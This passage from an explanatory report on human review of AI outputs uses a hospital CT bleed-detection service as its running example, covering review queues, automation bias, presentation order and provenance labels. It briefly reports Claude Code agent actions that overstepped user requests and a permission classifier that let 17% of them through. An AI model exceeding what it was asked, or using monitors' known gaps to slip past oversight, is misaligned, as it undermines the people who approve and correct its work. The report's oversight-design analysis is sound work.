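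Reviewers also get tired and busy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the expert's accuracy vary with the number of cases already handled. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits each expert's workload, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for deferring depend on how busy the experts are. A tool that accounts for workload might defer a doubtful scan when reviewers are free but report the same scan without review when the queue is long. The hospital should decide in advance whether to accept this difference, since the patient's risk is the same in both cases.

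### Fixed rules and random samples

A fixed rule sends every case of a certain type to a person, whatever the tool's confidence. The CT service could require review of all scans from infants, scans taken after brain surgery, and scans from a new scanner in its first month. This catches confident errors only in the types of case that somebody thought to list, and reviewers spend time on many correct results.

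Claude Code's automatic mode replaces most permission requests with fixed rules and a classifier. The rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. They also allow edits to files within the project, because users can review those edits through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user asked for. The second sample is small, but the results show that a selector can rarely interrupt people and still miss a substantial share of the dangerous cases.

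Fixed rules can weaken over time as people add exceptions to save effort. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a request for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A hospital should therefore require a named person to approve every exemption from review and give each one an expiry date.

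Random samples of unflagged cases can reveal confident errors that nobody foresaw, but they are a poor way to catch individual errors. Suppose the selector flags 214 scans, including 16 of the tool's 20 errors, which leaves four errors among the other 1,786 scans. If reviewers read 50 of the unflagged scans at random each day, which takes five hours, they will find one error about every nine days.

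The hospital samples scans at random to measure how many errors the selector misses. If reviewers read n random scans and find no errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. After 1,500 scans, or 30 days, that limit would be 0.2%. If there were four errors in every 1,786 scans, reviewers would probably find about three in that time, which would show that the selector misses errors. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see, which the hospital can test separately by inserting known wrong outputs, called seeded errors.

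*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) uses random audits to decide which cases can skip review. Analysts keep checking cases in a given score range until recent audits support automating it. A hospital could likewise have radiologists read every scan from a new scanner until a sample shows that the AI tool works on that scanner's images.

### What two reviewers can check in a day

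Of the 214 scans that the selector flags each day, 16 are real errors and 198 are correct results, so 7.5% of the flags are real errors. At six minutes each, they take 21.4 hours to review. The service has two reviewers with seven hours each, which leaves 3.9 minutes per scan. If they catch 70% of the flagged errors in that time, the service catches 56% of all errors:

share of errors caught = share flagged × share of flagged errors caught = 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

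About nine errors a day therefore remain. Reviewers never saw four of them and let the other five pass. Even perfect reviewers could catch at most 80% of errors, because the selector never sends them the rest.

Making the selector more sensitive could lead reviewers to catch fewer errors. Suppose a new setting flags 19 of the 20 errors but also 600 correct results. The reviewers would have 81 seconds per scan. If they then caught only 40% of the flagged errors, the share of all errors caught would fall to 38%. Keeping the original setting and adding a third reviewer would probably help more, since it would allow 5.9 minutes per scan.

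The hospital also has to count the correct results that reviewers overrule. If they overrule 5% of the 198 correct results, they introduce about ten errors a day, nearly as many as the 11 they fix.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a similar calculation for a system that sorts clinical notes. Its selector sent 27.7% of cases to review. These cases contained about 861 errors, leaving about 564 in the cases the system accepted. If reviewers corrected 70% of the errors they received, they would fix about 603, or 42% of all errors. The 70% is an assumption in this paper too, and no clinicians tested it.

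Daily averages also hide the effect of busy periods. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, model a radiology department as a queue. In their simplest model, one radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, and both arrivals and reading times vary at random. The average wait before reading begins is then:

average wait = average reading time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

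where ρ is the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. With a reading time of six minutes, the average wait is 6 minutes if she is busy half the time, 54 minutes at 90%, and 114 minutes at 95%. A rota that keeps reviewers fully occupied therefore produces very long waits. If the amount of work exceeds the time available, the queue keeps growing. At six minutes a scan, the two CT reviewers could read only 140 of the 214 flagged scans, leaving 74 for the next day.

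### Which case comes first

A service that can't read every case at once needs an order that accounts for the probability of an error, the severity of the harm and the time left to prevent it. Suppose three flagged scans are waiting when a radiologist sits down. The tool has rated all three as clear, and each takes six minutes to read. The table lists them in order of arrival.

| Patient | Chance that "clear" is wrong | Harm if wrong (1–10) | Minutes left | Chance × harm ÷ minutes left |
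|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outpatient with an old injury | 45% | 1 | 1,440 | 0.0003 |
| B: stable two days after a fall | 30% | 5 | 240 | 0.006 |
| C: on blood thinners and losing consciousness | 20% | 10 | 15 | 0.13 |

If the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, she finishes C's after 18 minutes, three minutes too late. Putting the tool's least confident results first produces the same order, because confidence doesn't measure how ill the patient is or how soon treatment must start. Sorting by the score in the last column puts C first, and she finishes that scan in six minutes.

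This formula is a simple illustration. Clinicians would have to set the harm values, estimate the time left from the patient's condition, and test the resulting order on past cases. They would also need a separate route for scans that the tool confidently rates as showing bleeding. These results are unlikely to be wrong, so the scans would rank low in a queue for finding errors. But the emergency team needs to know about them immediately.

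Some alerts are useful only if a person reviews them before a fixed deadline. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, an alert expires if no analyst reaches it before the payment settles. An analyst who reviews old alerts in order of arrival may spend the day on payments that nobody can stop any more.

In many hospitals, radiologists still read every scan and the AI tool only changes the order. Thompson, Levine and colleagues model this arrangement with three classes: emergencies, scans the tool rates as positive, and scans it rates as negative. The radiologist stops reading a scan in the last class whenever a more urgent one arrives. A bleed that the tool misses goes into this class, so the patient may wait longer than without the tool. The hospital can limit this risk by setting a maximum wait, after which any unread scan moves to the front.

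The model also predicts that triage saves the most time when a department is busy and short of staff. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, using 11,252 chest scans from one US academic hospital. The scans came from before and after the hospital introduced a tool that prioritises suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. For patients who had an embolism, the average time to a first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. At nights, weekends and holidays, when scans arrived less often, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

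Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the improvement. The average also covers every patient with an embolism, so it could hide longer waits for those the tool missed. The tool misses about one embolism in ten, according to its manufacturer's figures. A hospital should therefore measure waiting times separately for patients whose embolisms the tool misses.

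### Alarm limits from the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have long had to limit how many signals reach one person. Two standards, ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, cover the management of their alarms. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives typical targets, along with limits beyond which a plant should act:

| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
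| Average alarms per operator per 10 minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| High-priority alarms | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Medium-priority alarms | About 15% | Over 25% |
| Low-priority alarms | About 80% | Under 50% |

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the standards treat 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. The committees based their targets largely on member companies' practical experience, so the targets are a sensible starting point rather than experimental results.

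The limit for ten-minute periods exists because a good hourly average can hide an alarm flood. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* explains that the priority shares are needed because a high priority no longer distinguishes an alarm when too many alarms have it. The shares apply to the alarms operators receive, so a plant could assign priorities sensibly and still fail the test if a few high-priority alarms keep going off.

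In the CT service, 214 flags in 14 hours of reviewing is about 15 per reviewer per hour, which is above the target of 12 but below the action limit. Even the target is too high here, because each scan takes six minutes to review, so a reviewer can handle at most ten an hour. The hospital should therefore calculate its own limit from the time a review takes.

The priority shares are easier to transfer, and would give the service about 11 high-priority flags a day, 32 medium and 171 low. If 80 flags a day arrive as high priority, the hospital should check for a badly set threshold rather than downgrade urgent patients to meet the target.

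### A mammography trial and a sepsis alert

The Swedish MASAI trial offers some of the best evidence on using AI to decide how much human attention a case receives. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Swedish breast screening normally uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the tool scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the tool's findings.

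*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that reading workload fell by 44% with AI, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. An earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a smaller difference in detection that was not statistically significant, and a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

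The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer are missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a ratio of up to 1.20, so AI-supported screening was no worse by that standard, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

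The trial tested choosing cases and showing radiologists the tool's findings together, so it can't separate their benefits. It also kept at least one radiologist on every examination, which limited the harm from a confident error. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of two versions of a screening model, found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received the highest score. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would have gone to a single reader. Some of them were probably not visible at the time of screening, so a second reader would not have found them all.

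The MASAI results also qualify the evidence from Claude Code. Cancer was rarer in MASAI than errors are in the CT service, yet radiologists in the control group still found almost three-quarters of the cases. Rarity alone does not make review useless when trained people have searching as their main task. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were working on a coding task that the permission requests interrupted.

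Epic's sepsis alert is an older example of a selector that performed poorly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) while alerting on 18% of all hospitalisations, according to the NHLBI, a US health research institute. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, according to Patient Safety Solutions, so staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

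Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found it better than the original at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff still had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce that number considerably but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

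The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

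## What the reviewer sees, and when

Once a scan reaches the radiologist, her chance of catching an error depends on what the screen shows and in what order. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes when she has enough evidence. This works only if the cues are available and she notices them and interprets them correctly.

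### From cues to interface requirements

In practice, a reviewer can't use a cue that the system hides, delivers late or scatters across several programs. The radiologist's most important cue is the scan itself. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, an evaluation of three bleeding-detection tools on 3,902 head scans, notes that human readers could often dismiss false alarms easily. A radiologist can do this only if she has the original images next to the tool's marks.

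The table gives five requirements that the CT service could adopt, each with a test.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What the scan shows | The complete original scan opens with the tool's result, and one click hides the tool's marks | Open a sample of results and check that every image is there |
| Whether the tool analysed the whole scan | The screen distinguishes "no bleed found" from "not analysed" and "partly analysed" | Send half a scan, then disconnect the tool's server |
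| Whether the supplier tested the tool on scans like this one | A warning next to the rating gives the reason, such as "untested scanner" | Submit scans from outside the tested range |
| How likely a bleed is | The probability shown matches the frequency of bleeds at this hospital | Compare the two every quarter |
| Whether the tool has changed | Every result shows the tool's version, and radiologists receive a notice before an update takes effect | Install an update and ask radiologists what changed |

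The second requirement matters because scans sometimes never reach the tool's server. If the screen is blank both when this happens and when the tool finds nothing, the radiologist may mistake a technical failure for a clear result.

For the third, the supplier has to state the tested range. Software can check part of it automatically, because scan files record the machine's settings. Other problems are harder to recognise. In their head CT example, Gaube and colleagues list movement, changes after surgery, calcium deposits and the streaks caused by dense material. A second model could look for these, but it would miss some, so the lack of a warning doesn't prove a scan is within range.

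The fourth requirement asks for calibrated probabilities. A tool is calibrated if, for every rating p,

P(bleed | rating = p) = p.

Suppose the tool rated 1,000 scans last quarter as having about a 2% chance of a bleed. If it is calibrated, roughly 20 of those patients had one. If 60 did, "2%" means 6%, and the hospital should correct the figure or stop showing it. Small errors are hard to detect because, even with a calibrated tool, the number of bleeds would vary by chance from about 12 to 29.

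An update notice should explain how the tool's behaviour has changed. Radiologists may have learned that the old version often mistook calcium for blood. If the new version makes this mistake less often but misses more small bleeds, their experience will mislead them.

The radiologist may miss an on-screen cue because the layout is poor or she has too little time. The out-of-range warning therefore belongs beside the rating, where she is already looking. It also has to be fairly rare, since radiologists will probably stop reading a warning that appears on every third scan. The hospital can test whether radiologists notice the warning by asking them, straight after a scan, whether there was one and what it said.

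Gaube and colleagues suggest helping overseers interpret cues through training, feedback on past cases, and clear standards for what counts as a problem. Knowing where the tool tends to fail is particularly useful. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* covers 4,946 scans that 18 hospitals took in 2020. The tool it studied missed 12.4% of bleeds. Of the missed bleeds, 48.5% were just under the skull and 42.4% were in the subarachnoid space, the fluid-filled layer around the brain. A radiologist who knows this can check both places when the tool rates a scan as clear. These figures describe an old version of one product, so a hospital would need current figures for its own tool.

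### Errors of commission and omission

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, the CT tool marks a calcium deposit as blood and the radiologist reports a bleed. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt her to. For example, the tool rates a scan as clear and the radiologist stops searching.

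Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied errors of commission. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, once with AI marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false AI mark.

Without the AI, the three least experienced readers rated 63% of the places it had falsely marked as certainly normal. With the AI, they rated only 23% as certainly normal and recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of 30 cases instead of 9. The three most experienced readers rated 63% as certainly normal either way. But the marks also helped the least experienced readers find all the aneurysms instead of 69% of them, so removing the tool would also do harm.

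The study is small, with nine readers and 20 scans. It also reveals little about errors of omission, because the researchers chose the scans to test false alarms. However, many readers said they weren't worried about aneurysms the software might miss, because they assumed its makers had designed it to miss very few. That assumption could easily lead to errors of omission.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced,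 the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good commercial tool's would be. It's hard to say which way this affects the result, since radiologists might trust a tool even more if it rarely fails.

The problem also affects doctors who have learned about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The group given the chatbot's normal recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while the group given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

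The trial had no group without AI, so part of this difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Still, the result suggests a hospital shouldn't rely on training alone to meet Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias.

A reviewer can also resist a wrong output in one decision and follow it in the next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside AI estimates of cancer risk, some of them wrong. When residents classified a finding correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. In the CT service, a radiologist might report a small bleed that the tool had rated as unlikely, but recommend less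 urgent treatment than she would have without the tool. The hospital should therefore check radiologists' recommendations as well as their findings.

The size of the effect varies widely between settings. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly followed their own judgement rather than the AI's advice. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, which may explain much of the difference. Because results differ this much, a hospital can't take its own radiologists' error rate from a published study.

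### Three orders of presentation

Designers can choose when the reviewer sees the machine's output. In the CT service, there are three main options:

- Machine first: the scan opens with the tool's rating and marks already showing.
- Person first: the radiologist enters her own finding, the software stores it, and only then does the tool's result appear. She can then change her mind.
- On request: the tool's result stays hidden unless she clicks to see it.

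*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* gives radiology's terms for when the radiologist sees the AI's results. The AI is a "first reader" if the radiologist reviews what it has already picked out, a "concurrent reader" if she sees its results while reading, and a "second reader" if she reads the images without it and then checks them again with its results.

The main argument against showing reviewers the AI's output first is anchoring, the tendency for the first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion at all. Reading scans is a different task from shopping, but seeing a rating of "clear" first could similarly affect how carefully a radiologist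 searches.

Showing reviewers the AI output first saves time. The readers in the aneurysm study took 136 seconds per scan with the AI marks and 179 without. If they had to judge each scan before seeing the marks, they would lose at least some of this saving. Wrong outputs reduce the saving too. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study of head CT in which a false alarm added 74 seconds to the median reading time and a missed bleed added 65.

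Showing the output only on request spares reviewers advice they don't want, but it is risky if reviewers ask for help only when they are unsure. A radiologist who confidently overlooks a thin bleed would never see that the tool had marked it. The software could solve this by automatically showing the tool's result whenever it contradicts her finding.

The order also has to hold outside the viewing screen. In a German breast screening programme, radiologists could choose between viewing software with and without AI support. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the AI's "normal" label was already visible in their list of cases. Some radiologists read all the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and then switched software for the rest, so the label was influencing their work before they had opened an image.

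In the CT service, the review queue could reveal the tool's result in the same way. If it contains only scans the selector flagged, radiologists will expect a problem before they look. The hospital can hide which scans were flagged by mixing its random sample of unflagged scans, unmarked, into the same queue. For suspected bleeds, an immediate alert is more important than an independent first opinion, so the hospital should send the alert whatever order it uses for other scans.

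### The case for judging first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought "cognitive forcing functions" into research on AI-assisted decisions. These are features that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think, such as the checklists and diagnostic time-outs that doctors already used. The paper argues that people form a general impression of the AI's competence and follow or ignore it accordingly, rarely analysing each recommendation. People who have already committed to an answer are likely to be curious about why the AI disagrees, and to look at its reasons more carefully.

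They tested this by showing 199 online participants pictures of meals and asking them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A control group worked alone, and the others had help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the other three, called forcing designs, participants either decided first and could then update their answer, clicked to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

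Participants relied on wrong suggestions significantly less with the forcing designs than with the two simple ones, although they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, the forcing designs were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to those who don't.

This evidence is reasonable support for designs that force people to think, but weaker support for asking hospital staff to make their own judgment before they see the AI's. The main comparison grouped the three forcing designs together, and the participants were laypeople with nothing at stake.

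Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders by asking 70 US physicians to diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%.

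The AI alone scored at least as well as any group of physicians, so following it was usually a good strategy, and its answers contained no planted errors. The trial therefore shows that physicians who judge first can lose some of the benefit of good advice, but it offers little evidence about resisting bad advice.

The trial also found that physicians' opinions influenced the model's. Physicians who went first pasted their opinions into the chatbot along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of the cases where the physician went first, but in only 3% of the others. This influence sometimes occurred even when the model had been instructed to ignore the physician's answers. A service that uses a language model should therefore generate and store the model's opinion before the model receives the person's. The CT tool receives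 only the scan, so it doesn't have this problem.

### When judging first did not help

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the most direct evidence against judging first, a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

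The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

Some of the physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer. According to Neely, this did not improve their performance. In the final block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

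Neely also lists the study's limits. Participants did a laboratory task that tested a single diagnostic skill, 38% of them were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The researchers call the results initial evidence. With only 48 physicians, the 13-point gap in the last block may be partly due to chance, so it is too early to conclude that judging first makes people perform worse.

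One possible explanation is that judging first protects a decision only as far as the person's own judgement is reliable. If a physician finds the sounds difficult to classify, her first answer may be little better than a guess, and she has little reason to defend it when the AI disagrees. Reviewers can also defer to the AI when they reassess their first answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

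The CT service should therefore treat judging first as a design to test, not a proven safeguard. It is most promising for experienced radiologists who can read head scans well without the tool. Even they benefit from seeing the tool's result afterwards. In the 2020 study of 18 hospitals, the original radiology reports missed 10.9% of bleeds, and the AI found 29 of those. The hospital could try each order for a few weeks and compare the errors, provided the software records whether each finding came before or after the tool's result.

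The heart-sound study also suggests that reviewers may not notice even when a tool gets dramatically worse. The clinical safety officer should therefore track how often radiologists disagree with the tool on each scanner. If disagreements double in a week, every radiologist should see a warning next to the tool's ratings for that scanner.

### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

Designers often add an explanation, such as a highlighted region, a confidence figure or a reason in words, to help reviewers decide whether to trust an output. It helps if reviewers accept more of the right outputs, fewer of the wrong ones, or both. Suppose radiologists accept 90% of the CT tool's right results and 60% of its wrong ones. If an explanation raises these figures to 95% and 65%, radiologists agree with the tool more often but are no better at telling right results from wrong ones.

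Several recent experiments found no improvement in this ability. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice based on more than one type of data. Varying the level of detail and whether the advice came with an explanation in words affected how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. Overall, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

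Explaining the system's uncertainty in words didn't help either in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Participants judged factual claims with an AI system's help, and the type of explanation made no measurable difference to how often they followed wrong advice, though some found errors by comparing an explanation with the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations and looked at them, but their confidence and the number of recommendations they accepted stayed about the same. The researchers concluded that participants took the explanations as reassurance rather than as evidence to check.

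Explanations seem to work better when they make an output easy to check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people open the analysis behind each of a chatbot's claims. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims less accurate. Showing the program code was less effective for incorrect claims, possibly because code is harder to follow. The researchers measured how accurate the claims seemed, though, and people might not act on that impression.

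*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly concluded that hints helped when they made the right answer easier to verify, for example by narrowing a long text down to one possibility. When the system offered two possible answers and the second was correct, people often failed to choose it, possibly because they had anchored on the first.

A simple display of uncertainty can also help if it draws on an independent check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the case scores,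 which the software averaged. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them helped. If all three models behind the light make the same mistake as the chatbot, a green light could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

When the CT tool rates a scan "bleed", a mark on the image is a useful explanation because the radiologist can look at that spot. A "clear" rating is much harder to explain because there is nothing to mark. The hospital could show the places where the tool most often misses bleeds and ask the radiologist to check them before she accepts a "clear". It should test whether this helps her find more bleeds or whether she just learns to click through the list.

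## Labelling human input so that the system can recognise it

When the radiologist objects to a "clear" rating, the software has to store her objection, most simply as a number. Suppose the CT tool gives a 3% probability of a bleed, a second model gives 5%, and the software records the radiologist's firm judgement of "bleed" as 95%. The database then holds the scores 0.03, 0.05 and 0.95.

A program that reads these scores later can't tell whether 0.95 came from a radiologist or from a third model. Let g be the step that turns an input into a stored value, and f any rule that the software applies afterwards. If

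g(radiologist, 0.95) = g(model, 0.95) = 0.95,

then f gives the same result for both, because it receives the same number. However carefully engineers design the later rule, it can't give the radiologist's objection special treatment.

Saving the objection as text preserves more, but a note such as "Disagree, thin bleed on the left" doesn't reliably show who wrote it, which scan it refers to or whether anyone has resolved it. The software therefore needs a provenance label, which is data attached to an input to record who or what produced it, when, and in what role.

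### What to record

The table sets out a possible record for the CT service and fills it in for one objection.

| Field | Possible values | What it makes possible | The radiologist's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Human, machine, or machine text edited by a human | Rules that apply only to human input | Human |
| Identity and role | A verified person or software version, and its role | Checking permissions and asking the person later | Staff member 417, reporting radiologist |
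| Authority level | A rank that the hospital gives to each role | Deciding which input prevails in a conflict | Level 2 (the tool has level 4) |
| Kind | Fact, correction, objection, instruction or stop | Handling each kind differently | Objection: thin bleed under the skull |
| Scope | One scan, one patient, one scanner or the whole service | Applying the input to the right cases only | This scan |
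| Time and expiry | When it arrived and when it lapses | Finding the latest input and ending temporary rules | 02:14, until an authorised radiologist changes it |
| Order | Before or after the person saw the machine's output | Separating independent judgements from reactions | Own finding stored at 02:12, tool's rating shown at 02:13 |

Each kind of input calls for a different response. A fact, such as "the patient takes blood thinners", may change how urgent the scan is. A correction replaces a wrong value, such as the patient's age. An objection disputes an output and should keep the case open until somebody resolves the objection. An instruction governs later actions, while a stop command has to take effect immediately. If the screen offers only a comment box, the software has to infer which kind the radiologist means.

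The software can fill in most of the seven fields from the radiologist's login, the scan she has open and the clock. She only has to press "disagree" and mark the bleed, which keeps the override to the two actions it should take.

The hospital should rank the authority of each role separately for each type of decision. A single ranking might put the clinical lead and the safety officer at level 1, reporting radiologists at level 2, emergency doctors at level 3 and the AI tool at level 4. This would place the emergency doctor below the radiologist even on whether the patient is fit for surgery, which the emergency doctor knows more about. With separate rankings, the combination rule, which turns several judgements into one outcome, can use the right ranking for each decision.

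If the radiologist changes her mind after seeing the tool's rating, the software should add a second record and keep the first. Otherwise, the hospital can't measure how often the tool leads radiologists to abandon correct findings.

### Tracing a judgement with W3C PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published a general model for recording where data come from in 2013. The model, PROV, has three basic elements. Entities are things such as a scan or a report, activities are processes that use or produce them, and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. In the CT service, the links would look like this:

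- The tool's analysis (an activity) used the scan (an entity) and generated the "clear" rating (another entity). The responsible agent is the tool, version 4.2.
- The radiologist's reading used the scan and generated her finding. She is the responsible agent, and she acted on behalf of the hospital.
- The final report derives from her finding.

An auditor can follow these links back from the report to see whose judgement it contains. The links also show whether a judgement was independent. The radiologist's reading used the scan but not the tool's rating. If the rating had been on her screen, the software would have added a link from the reading to the rating.

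The same method can expose circular agreement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the chatbot often repeated the diagnoses that physicians had pasted into it. PROV would link the chatbot's answer to the physician's opinion, so the software would not count that answer as an independent second opinion.

PROV has no standard field for authority or expiry, so the hospital would have to add them. It also doesn't verify what is entered, so if the software names the wrong person as the agent, the history will be false even though it looks in order.

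### Approved machine text is not a human judgement

Suppose a language model drafts the sentence "No intracranial haemorrhage" and the radiologist signs it after four seconds without opening the scan. If the software then lists her as the author, the database records the model's output as a human judgement.

Such false labels can hide the tool's errors. Suppose the tool gets 20 of the day's 2,000 scans wrong, and the language model copies its ratings into the drafts. Radiologists sign 1,600 drafts without checking them, including 16 wrong ones, and correct the other four errors. When the hospital compares the tool's ratings with the signed reports, it finds four disagreements, which suggests an error rate of 0.2% instead of 1%. If the supplier trains the next version on these reports, the 16 errors will count as correct answers.

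When a person signs a machine-written draft, the software should keep the draft's source as "machine" and record the signature as a separate event. The signature shows who took responsibility for the report, but it is much weaker evidence of what that person thought. For example, Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of permission requests, so a single approval is little evidence that the user checked the command.

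The software can also record whether the radiologist opened the images and how long she spent on them. These records are useful but hard to interpret, because four seconds may be too short for a difficult scan but reasonable for a repeat of one she has just read. A finding she entered before seeing the draft is better evidence of her own judgement.

When the radiologist edits a machine-written draft, the software should compare it with the signed report and label each statement separately. If she changes "no haemorrhage" to "thin haemorrhage on the left", that statement is hers, but she may not have checked the next sentence about the sinuses. A statement in which she only corrects a comma should still be labelled as machine text. Dictated statements should be labelled as hers, because the judgement is hers even though a program typed the words.

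### Authenticating the human channel

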